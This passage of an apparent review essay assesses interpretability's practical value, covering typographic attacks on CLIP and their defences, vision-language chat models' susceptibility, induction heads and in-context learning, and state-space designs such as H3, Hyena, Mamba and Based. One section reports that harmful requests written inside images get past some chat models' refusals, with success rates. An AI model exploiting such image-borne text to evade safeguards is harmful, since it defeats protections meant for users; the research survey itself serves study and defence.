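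All these comparisons leave out the most obvious defence, which is to find the text and blur it. A reviewer suggested this to Hufe and colleagues, who ran an off-the-shelf text detector on each picture and blurred every region it marked. Blurring beat Dyslexify at all five model sizes. On pictures with pasted words, average accuracy was 52.3% with no defence, 72.4% with Dyslexify and 76.8% with blurring. On ordinary pictures, the three accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points.

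Hufe and colleagues reply that the text detector has to run on every picture, while Dyslexify is a one-off change that needs no extra computation afterwards, which is a real advantage for anyone processing many images. They also point out that blurring provides no insight into the model, but that doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants correct labels. They reported the blurring results only for printed words pasted on by computer, which are probably easier to detect than handwriting on a crumpled note, so blurring may not do better on real photographs.

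The team didn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about it. They argue that this isn't feasible because an attacker cannot use gradients to improve a written word. This argument is weak because an attacker could still try one word after another, as Goh and colleagues did.

### What the 2021 study contributed

All of these groups cite Goh and colleagues for the attack, and fewer people would probably have worked on defences without the 2021 article's publicity. Its account of the neurons contributed much less to the defences themselves. If anything, the account was discouraging, because multimodal neurons suggest that removing CLIP's ability to read would damage its ability to recognise objects.

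Dyslexify takes its method from sources other than the 2021 article by Goh and colleagues. Hufe and colleagues adapted their score from a 2024 technique that tracks attention to detect malicious instructions in a language model's input, and probes are a general tool older than CLIP. They also could not have borrowed a list of text-reading attention heads from the 2021 article, because Goh and colleagues studied CLIP models with an older, convolutional design that makes very little use of attention.

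The 2021 article may have inspired later work by showing that parts of CLIP made sense to a human reader, but the 2025 defence needed from it only the knowledge that written words fool CLIP, which behavioural testing would have supplied. The article described the problem but did not lead to the solution. Dyslexify has a much better claim to be a payoff of interpretability, since the method depends on finding the heads before removing them. However, it came two years after the critics' challenge, and I know of no evidence that anyone uses it in a product.

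### Models that combine vision and language

Chat models that accept pictures usually pass them through an image encoder, often one trained the same way as CLIP, to a language model. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured how far the weakness carries over. They photographed 1,162 scenes, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, then covered the word in a copy of each picture. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

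They then asked chat models whether the picture showed the object or the thing named on the note. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |

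The LLaVA models are the most informative because they share one image encoder, made by OpenAI. Used alone as a CLIP classifier, that encoder was right only 33.9% of the time when the word was visible. Combined with a 34-billion-parameter language model, it was right 84.9% of the time. The encoder's activations must therefore still carry information about the object, as Rohin Shah had suspected. However, a larger language model does not always do better, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one.

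Training data also matters a great deal. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten models of one CLIP design, each trained on a different collection of images and captions. The models' accuracy with the notes visible ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. That gap is larger than the gain from most of the defences, and a developer can benefit from it by testing candidates and picking the best, without knowing what happens inside them.

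Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but more recent tests still find weaknesses to a related attack, in which the text in the picture is a harmful request. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports that such pictures succeeded 22% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8% against GPT-4o. The same requests succeeded more often when typed as text, at 47% and 36% respectively.

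Ablating heads has so far done little to protect chat models from typographic attacks. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, ablated the reading heads in the image encoders of seven recent models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The average improvement on questions about pictures with misleading text ranged from 0.01 to 1.7 percentage points, though they describe the gains as substantial. Hufe and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, since Dyslexify stops the word from reaching the class token but many chat models use all the patches, where the word is still present.

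Developers also have a reason to keep these models' ability to read, since people expect an assistant to make sense of receipts, road signs and screenshots. A more useful goal is a model that reads when the task calls for it and otherwise relies on the rest of the picture. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture. Instructing the encoder to ignore text made it more robust to wrong labels pasted across ImageNet pictures, and a different instruction made it focus on the words. This method doesn't require finding out which attention heads do the reading.

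## Induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning

In-context learning is when a language model gets better at a task by using material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a capable model will translate the fourth. Researchers noticed this ability while using GPT-2, and it became famous with GPT-3 in 2020, before anyone had worked out what inside the network was responsible. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reverse-engineered some tiny transformers and found attention heads, which they called induction heads, that could account for part of in-context learning. Researchers now understand fairly well what these heads do on simple text, but they are much less sure how much of in-context learning the heads explain.

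### How an induction head works

An induction head completes the pattern [A][B] ... [A] with [B]. Suppose a model is reading the first page of *Harry Potter* and its tokens split the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The full name has appeared once, and the text has now reached "D", "urs" for the second time. Here [A] is "urs" and [B] is "ley". Two heads in different layers produce the next token:

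1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies across which token is there. The position of the first "ley" now holds two pieces of information: the token is "ley", and it came after "urs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "urs", with the record at every earlier position of what came before it. The record at the first "ley" matches, so that position gets most of the head's attention.
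3. The induction head copies the token at that position and so raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

An induction head's attention from position i to position j grows with exp(qᵢ · kⱼ), where the query qᵢ describes the token at i and the key kⱼ describes the token at j − 1. The token at j is used for copying but has almost no effect on the matching. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this because a head in the first layer has no record of preceding tokens to compare. GPT-2 also seems to get the same result another way, in which an early head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and a later head attends one position further along.

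The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works on pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore look for induction heads with random text, where the model cannot fall back on knowledge of the language. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) takes N = 1,000 common tokens in a random sequence, repeats the sequence once, and scores each head by

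I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives from position i to position j. The score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy, so a perfect induction head scores 1. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that the best head scored between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head.

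### The 2022 study

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models, though they called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They studied 34 transformers, saving copies of each during training. Some had one to six layers and only attention heads. Others also had MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that work on one position at a time. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the right token on repeated random text and raised that token's score.

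Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning using a model's loss on a token, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. They took the loss on the 500th token of a text, subtracted the loss on the 50th, and averaged over many texts. A more negative number means the model benefits more from the earlier text. This measure is broader than a test of few-shot learning, which gives a model a few worked examples of a task and checks its answers, and it doesn't depend on the choice of task.

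This score changed abruptly during training. At first, the gain between the two positions was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

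The models' predictions on *Harry Potter* changed as one would expect from induction heads. The models got much better at predicting the "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys", and worse at predicting the "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that, at the point in training when both appear, models may be learning to combine heads from different layers in general, with induction as only one of the results. They ran two kinds of experiment to test whether induction heads were responsible for in-context learning.

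In the first, they changed the architecture so that even a one-layer model could form induction heads. Each head's key became a mixture of the current position's key and the previous one's, in a proportion set by training:

kⱼ ← σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

If induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, one-layer models with this "smeared key" should show the jump that ordinary one-layer models lack. They did, and two-layer models with the change showed it earlier than usual.

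In the second, they ablated heads one at a time in the small models. In those with only attention heads, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. With MLP layers the result is harder to read, because in-context learning could also come from MLP layers and heads working together. They had no ablations for the large models. They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
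|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the evidence for the bold part of the hypothesis was mainly timing, judged from at most 15 saved copies per model, and resemblance to the small models. Olsson and colleagues also found suggestive examples in the 13-billion-parameter model. One head that passed the random-text test also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. Both heads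 seem to match on similarity instead of exact repetition, but two hand-picked heads are weak evidence of how often this happens.

One of Olsson and colleagues' own results should have made readers cautious about the in-context learning score. After the jump, the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models are far better at learning a task from examples, so the score doesn't capture most of that difference. Olsson and colleagues found that the large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, but the score only measures improvement after the 50th.

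### Later tests in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran ablations of a kind the 2022 study lacked and measured few-shot accuracy directly in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads on repeated random text and replaced the output of the top 1% or 3% with its average. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

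In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to distinguish fruit-animal pairs from furniture-profession pairs. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy after ten examples, with 3% of heads affected. In the last column, the researchers left the heads on but stopped them attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens, which is the attention pattern that defines induction.

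| Model and task | No change | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated | Induction pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 84.1% | 61.2% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% | 83.3% |

The effect also appeared on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective from objective sentences, ablating 1% of its heads, chosen from the induction heads, removed 63.8% of the benefit it got from examples, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out other mechanisms.

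*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task. To find function vector heads, the researchers recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then inserted that output while the model read a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers. If the correct answer became more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

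Yin and Steinhardt scored attention heads as induction heads and as function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But the scores were correlated, and the top function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating induction heads can therefore also remove some function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still did serious harm, and the gap widened as models got larger.

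The result also depended on the measure. The one used by Olsson and colleagues reversed it in models above 345 million parameters, where ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function vector heads, though less so in the larger of these models. Yin and Steinhardt think much of the disagreement comes from using one name for two different abilities, and they recommend calling the older measure "token-loss difference".

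This is a serious objection to Crosbie and Shutova's conclusion, since they didn't separate induction heads from function vector heads. Their attention-blocking experiment partly answers it, because it targeted the induction pattern specifically. However, the blocked tokens included the labels in the examples, which a function vector head would probably also need to read. The tasks also differ, since "Foo" and "Bar" always appear among the examples, where a copying head can find them, but the opposite of a new word usually doesn't.

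Yin and Steinhardt also found evidence that Olsson and colleagues might be partly right. In the seven models whose training they could follow, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Induction heads may therefore help function vector heads develop, though Yin and Steinhardt present this as a conjecture. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes investigating this by training models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters while masking the loss on tokens that induction could predict, to see whether more abstract in-context learning still emerges.

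*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports a role for induction heads in copying. Its models had to learn to predict artificial sequences of tokens. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while ablating as many other heads did little. The same ablation made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse, but it stayed above chance.

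The 2026 results are more mixed. *Reading Without a Reader* ablated only the best induction head in each of its eight small models and measured how well they completed copied sequences. The effect was significant in three models but weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP layer next to the head did as much damage or more. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ablated 9% of heads in three models: a standard transformer, one that had gained layers during training, and one that ran some of its layers twice. Function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in all three. In the two nonstandard models, though, the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing with position in the text and eventually exceeded that from ablating function vector heads.

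These findings fit a narrower claim than the one from 2022. Induction heads account for much of a model's success when the answer can be copied from earlier text, and they help prediction late in a long text. In larger models, they seem to contribute little to few-shot learning, which is what most people mean by in-context learning.

### How much of a head strict induction explains

A head that passes the random-text test may still mostly do something else in ordinary text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the standard account in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. In causal scrubbing, researchers state which parts of a computation matter, then replace the activations in all the other parts with activations from an unrelated text. If they are right, the model should predict almost as well as before.

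The researchers used a two-layer model with only attention heads and tested it only on tokens where induction tends to be useful. The model's loss on these tokens was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The researchers scored each account of the heads by how much of this 0.053 difference the model recovered when only the parts named in the account received the real text.

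| Account of the induction heads | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account, as in the "Dursley" example | 35% |
| Adding the average effect of all the first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also matching on the last three tokens, not just one | 76% |
| Also including, unaltered, first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token | 91% |
| The same, but treating those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

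Redwood tested the parts of the standard account separately. The claim about what the head copies recovered 90% of the loss, but the claim that the head uses only the current token to decide where to attend recovered 51%. A head that uses three tokens can tell apart two places where the same word appears in different phrases. Redwood asked some of the induction heads paper's authors to guess the result for the standard account, and their guesses were roughly right, so they already knew the account was incomplete.

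In the December 2023 dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, one participant claimed that our world "does not have induction heads", meaning heads that the induction hypothesis explains well. An early guess put strict induction at less than 1% of an explanation, though this depended heavily on the metric. The participants then considered a more concrete test, which would replace a head with code that does strict induction and compare the loss with the loss when the head's output is replaced by its average. The estimate for this test was perhaps 10 to 20%, which seemed about right to them given the causal scrubbing work.

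That figure was an estimate given in conversation, while the 35% was measured under favourable conditions, on a tiny model and selected tokens. Both imply that the textbook rule does not explain most of what these heads contribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, says that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but that the core principle survives. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes token-by-token copying from copying at the level of meaning. The second kind might be what Olsson and colleagues saw in their translating head.

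The participants also disagreed about how complete an explanation must be. One argument was that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than about 98% of its performance describes a model no better than GPT-3.5, so it may leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more worrying. The reply was that the two models differ mostly in a few crucial places. Nanda's point that an incomplete explanation can still be useful matters more to an engineer, since fixing a model rarely requires understanding all of it. It does require understanding the relevant part, and the standard description of induction heads is wrong about how they choose where to attend.

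### Regex or reasoning

Charbel-Raphaël was unimpressed by induction heads. In his essay against interpretability, he wrote that researchers were maybe on track to reverse-engineer "the mechanism of regex in LLMs". A regex, or regular expression, is a pattern programmers use to search text, and it is easy to write one that finds a word's last appearance and returns whatever followed it. He admitted that this and nearby remarks came from feeling and weren't real arguments.

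A commenter replied that this "dramatically undersells" the paper by Olsson and colleagues, because the pattern was modus ponens, the rule, central to logic, that infers B from A and "if A then B". The commenter argued that many people doubt AI poses a serious danger because they doubt that language models reason at all, so evidence that something like reasoning emerges inside models as they grow would matter a great deal to science and society.

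An induction head predicts that B will follow A because B followed A before. It has no rule saying that B must follow A, so the comparison with modus ponens is wrong. This is also why it makes mistakes like the one about Mrs Potter. Olsson and colleagues chose the name by analogy with inductive reasoning, which generalises from past cases. The heads formed in every model they studied with at least two ordinary layers, so they did not find that induction emerges with scale. The regex comparison is fair for literal copying, but some heads match a word with its translation, which no simple search pattern could do.

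The commenter's point about the paper's purpose is stronger. Finding an understandable algorithm that recurs in models of many sizes is a scientific result, and Charbel-Raphaël's joke doesn't count against it. But neither side named anything an engineer could do with induction heads.

### What an engineer gained from the explanation

Potts credits induction heads for better state space models, such as H3. These models are improvements in architecture, separate from the explanation of in-context learning, which had only slight practical results before 2024.

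The smeared-key experiment is the best evidence in its favour. Olsson and colleagues worked out from the mechanism what a one-layer model lacked, and correctly predicted that supplying it would produce the jump in in-context learning. Behavioural testing would have shown that one-layer models fail, but not what to change inside a head. However, the result had little practical use in engineering, because adding a second layer has the same effect and practically every language model already has many layers.

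The explanation also helps people read training curves, since a bump early in training is probably induction heads forming. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. The proof covers a minimal task and a modified transformer, so it isn't yet a rule for scheduling real training runs.

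An engineer could learn most of what matters here from a simpler method:

1. Generate a sequence of random tokens and repeat it.
2. Measure the model's loss on the first copy and on the second.
3. Do the same for copies of the model saved during training.

When a random sequence of tokens is repeated, a model cannot predict the first copy, so any improvement on the second must come from copying. Testing models on such sequences would show whether a model can copy from its context and when in training it learned to, and that one-layer models barely can. Neither this test nor the measure of in-context learning used by Olsson and colleagues needs access to activations. The test cannot show which heads are responsible, or whether copying accounts for the improvement on ordinary text. Ablation answered both questions for small models, but Olsson and colleagues didn't use the answers to fix a model.

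Knowing which heads are induction heads would help an engineer who wanted to change them, but the usual test, which uses random text, misses some. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped a model's heads by how their weights connect, without running any text through the model. One group was responsible for virtually all of the model's copying of random tokens, but the five heads that the usual test had identified accounted for only 60.8%. The other heads in the group had almost no effect individually but duplicated the work, so switching off only those five would have left much of the copying in place.

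Some tools did follow later, and *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) lists two from 2025. One group blamed overactive induction heads for language models' tendency to get stuck repeating themselves, and proposed a penalty on individual heads to restore variety. An older remedy for this problem existed. In 2020, before anyone had described induction heads, researchers published a training method that penalises repetition in the model's output. Zisman and colleagues built heads that match several tokens at once into agents that learn tasks from their context, which made training more stable and reduced the data needed. This is a fairly clear payoff of interpretability because it copies a mechanism that researchers found inside a network, though it came after the critics had made their case.

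## Induction heads and the design of alternatives to attention

H3 and Based, the two models that Potts credits to induction heads, are among the designs meant to replace attention with something that takes less computation. The researchers who built H3 said that research on induction heads had influenced them, and few other engineering results from before 2024 have such an acknowledgement. But the influence came mainly through the choice of test tasks, and the most important of those tasks was much older than the research on induction heads. The strength of the example therefore depends on how much credit the choice of a good test deserves.

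### Why attention is expensive on long texts

An attention head builds its output at position i by averaging information from every position up to i:

yᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), summed over j from 1 to i

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key that determine where the head attends, and vⱼ is the information it copies from position j. Each is a list of d numbers. During training the model compares every token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. When it generates text, the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens (the KV cache) and go through them again for each new token, so memory use and the work per token both grow with the length of the text.

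A state-space model replaces this growing record with a running summary of fixed size, called the state. At each step it combines the old state x with the new input u, and computes an output y:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The model needs only the current state to generate the next token, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text gets. Older recurrent networks also kept a running summary, but they updated it nonlinearly, so the computer had to process training texts one token at a time. With a linear update, an input's effect on the output n steps later is always C Aⁿ B. The computer can calculate these factors in advance and process the whole text at once, in time proportional to N log N for N tokens.

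A state of fixed size cannot hold everything, and the early state-space models applied the same A and B matrices to every token, so they had no way to retain a surname but ignore a "the".

### The two tasks behind H3

State-space models did well on audio and time series but trailed transformers on text. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues trained two-layer models on two toy tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In the induction task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In the associative-recall task, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then the letter "a", and has to answer "2". They chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve variants of them accounts for most in-context learning.

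S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS) are earlier state-space models, and H3 is the new design.

| Model | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

From these failures Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering the token that came after a particular event, and comparing tokens at different places in the sequence. Their new layer supplies both by stacking two state-space models and multiplying their signals together:

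output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, as in attention, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose the sequence contains the pair "a 3" and later another "a". The layer can solve the task like this:

1. The shift model, whose state is simply a list of the most recent inputs, reports what the previous token was.
2. A multiplication lets the 3 into storage only because the token before it was "a".
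3. The diagonal model, whose state can last for the whole sequence, stores the 3 and keeps outputting it.
4. Another multiplication blocks that output until the current token is "a" again.

H3 does this in one layer, whereas a transformer needs two. The shift step also resembles the smeared key that Olsson and colleagues gave their one-layer models.

Fu and colleagues compared models of about 125 million parameters by their perplexity on ordinary web text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

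| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Without attention, the new layer closed most of the gap, which is the best evidence that the two tasks were useful. The last two rows weaken that evidence. In a model with two ordinary attention layers, replacing the old GSS layer with H3 improves perplexity by only 0.2, presumably because the attention layers can do the recall themselves. The headline results, in which models of up to 2.7 billion parameters beat transformers of the same size, came from hybrids with two attention layers. A 125-million-parameter H3 model without attention averaged 40.4% on a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 50.8% for a transformer and 53.9% for the hybrid.

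Fu and colleagues wrote that studies of the mechanisms inside transformers "have informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages". Their appendix sketches a two-layer attention model that solves the recall task, following the construction by Olsson and colleagues. They also described the H3 layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, an older approximation that drops the exponential from the attention formula so that a running sum can replace the KV cache. The hybrid generated up to 2.4 times as many tokens per second as a transformer. Much of that speed came from properties that state-space models already had and from a faster way of computing convolutions on graphics chips, neither of which depended on knowing about induction heads.

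### Hyena, and what the toy tasks missed

In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues generalised H3's alternation of memory and multiplication to any number of steps, and replaced its state-space models with freely learned filters as long as the input. They described their design tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They made the recall task harder with longer sequences and more possible tokens, and added tasks such as counting and arithmetic. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena answered 97.2% of recall questions correctly and H3 0.6%. On real text, a Hyena model of 355 million parameters nearly matched a transformer of the same size (9.2 perplexity against 9.1) with about a fifth less computation.

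Some people online quoted Hyena's creators as saying that the work "would not have been possible" without research on the mechanisms of transformers. The acknowledgements in their April 2023 draft contain no such statement. In the conclusion, they credit "simple guiding principles and evaluation on mechanistic interpretability benchmarks", which gives interpretability some credit, but less than the quotation does.

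By the end of that year it was clear that the benchmarks had been too easy. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models of several designs on the same data and looked for the places where designs that need less computation did worse than attention. They picked out tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text, such as "Matata" after a second "Hakuna", but left out pairs that were common in the training data, because a model could have memorised those. The remaining tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted, on average, for 82% of the gap between attention and the alternatives. The perplexities below are for models of about 360 million parameters.

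| Model | All tokens | Tokens that complete a repeated pair | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

A transformer with 70 million parameters did better on the repeated pairs than a Hyena model twenty times its size. This surprised Arora and colleagues because H3 and Hyena had solved earlier versions of the recall task almost perfectly. Those versions had one query per sequence, always in the same position, and fewer than 50 possible tokens. In real text, a model may have to recall several things at once, at varying distances, from a vocabulary of thousands. Hyena's fixed filters cannot adjust to the distance between a word and its earlier appearance, while attention recomputes which earlier words to use for each input.

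*Zoology* is therefore more direct evidence than the induction-head research that recall matters, as the designers had suspected. It also shows that a perfect score on a toy induction task guarantees little. The measurement needs only the model's predictions and a count of repeated pairs, so an engineer could have used it to find the weakness without knowing anything about attention heads. The measurement misses looser kinds of recall, such as remembering an idea that the text later rephrases.

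### Mamba

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, dealt with the fixed matrices themselves. In Mamba, the current token determines B, C and a step size that controls how fast the state changes. In the simplest case the update becomes:

gₜ = σ(W xₜ)

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

Here xₜ is the input, hₜ is the state, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. When g is close to 0, the model ignores the current token and keeps its state, and when g is close to 1, it clears the state and starts again from the current token. Gu and Dao call this selection. Selection rules out the convolution method that made earlier state-space models fast to train, so they had to develop a new algorithm to compute it efficiently.

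"Mamba: Linear-Time Sequence Modeling with Selective State Spaces" motivates its selection mechanism with "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". In selective copying, the tokens to remember are scattered at random among filler. H3 got 57.0% and Hyena 30.1%, while Mamba got 99.8%. Adding selection to H3's architecture raised its score to 99.7%, so selection was responsible for the improvement. In the induction task, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and then answered perfectly on sequences of more than a million. None of the other models coped with sequences more than twice as long as those they had trained on.

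The million-token result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model only had to remember one association and ignore everything else. Mamba's state has a fixed size, so if a long enough passage of random tokens appears twice, the model will fail to predict parts of the second copy. A transformer that stores the whole text does not have this limit.

On real text, however, Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on six standard tests, compared with 59.1% for a transformer of nearly the same size and 63.0% for one with 6 billion parameters. It was also the first model without attention to match transformers trained with a strong, modern recipe.

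### Based

Early in 2024 much of the *Zoology* team returned to the problem. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, proved that any recurrent model needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence to solve their harder recall task exactly. No clever design can get round this, so they asked how much recall a model can get from a given amount of memory. Their answer was Based, which combines two existing parts:

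- linear attention over the whole text, which keeps a summary of fixed size;
- ordinary attention over a small sliding window, for example the last 64 tokens.

Neither part is enough alone, because the window does not reach far back and linear attention "lacks the precision to perform local token shifts and comparisons". The two parts divide the work much as a previous-token head and an induction head do, but Arora and colleagues arrived at this design by scoring models on the recall task, without examining any heads. The table compares models of about 1.3 billion parameters.

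| Measure | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, all text | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Perplexity, repeated pairs | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.96 |
| Information retrieval, SWDE dataset | 42.0% | 30.8% | 25.9% |
| Information retrieval, FDA dataset | 73.2% | 24.4% | 12.9% |
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 0.99 | 24.28 | 25.69 |

Based was better than Mamba at recall and ran almost as fast, although Mamba did better on one of the retrieval datasets at about 360 million parameters. Both were still far worse than the transformer at finding a fact in a document. Potts calls Based a state space model, which is loose but defensible, since linear attention also updates a running state.

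### How much credit interpretability deserves

The tasks were not new. *Zoology* traces associative recall back to memory models from 1969 and 1982, and Fu and colleagues took their version from a 2016 paper on recurrent networks. Mamba's selective copying is a variation on another 2016 memory test, and other researchers had used the same variation in 2019. The name "induction" adds little, since *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) lists it as a synonym for associative recall.

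Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, assessed how much interpretability research contributed to Mamba. Chan considered this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on what AI systems can do, but doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit. Chan's reasons were that researchers had long studied how models perform toy tasks, and that Gu and Dao did not use the measures that Olsson and colleagues had developed. The second point is correct, since Gu and Dao trained small models to solve a recall puzzle and counted correct answers, without looking for induction heads. Chan was not very sure of this assessment, and another participant in the same discussion said that state-space models could have reached the same point without any of this research.

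This whole line of work relied on behavioural testing. *Mechanistic evaluation* points out that researchers comparing architectures on such tasks had not previously intervened on the models' internals. They looked at scores, guessed what was missing, and added it. Interpretability's contribution was the argument by Olsson and colleagues that recall of this kind lies behind most in-context learning, which gave researchers a reason to take an old puzzle seriously. That argument has since weakened for few-shot learning in larger models, but it led designers to a real fault, because language models do need to copy from their context.

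The link to induction heads is strongest for H3. Its creators acknowledged the influence, chose their tasks because of it, and built a layer that can carry out the steps of an induction head. Induction heads can fairly be said to have helped inspire H3, but Potts's "led to" is too strong, because the task was available anyway and the older GSS layer did almost as well when combined with some attention. The link is weaker for Mamba and weaker still for Based, whose immediate source was *Zoology*.

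Companies have released models that mix Mamba-style layers with attention, including AI21's Jamba and IBM's Granite 4.0. The developers of the strongest closed models publish little about their architecture, so outsiders cannot tell how far the idea has spread. The idea of mixing the two kinds of layer did not come from interpretability, since experiments with GSS had already shown that adding attention layers improved the model.

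### Retrieval heads and the KV cache

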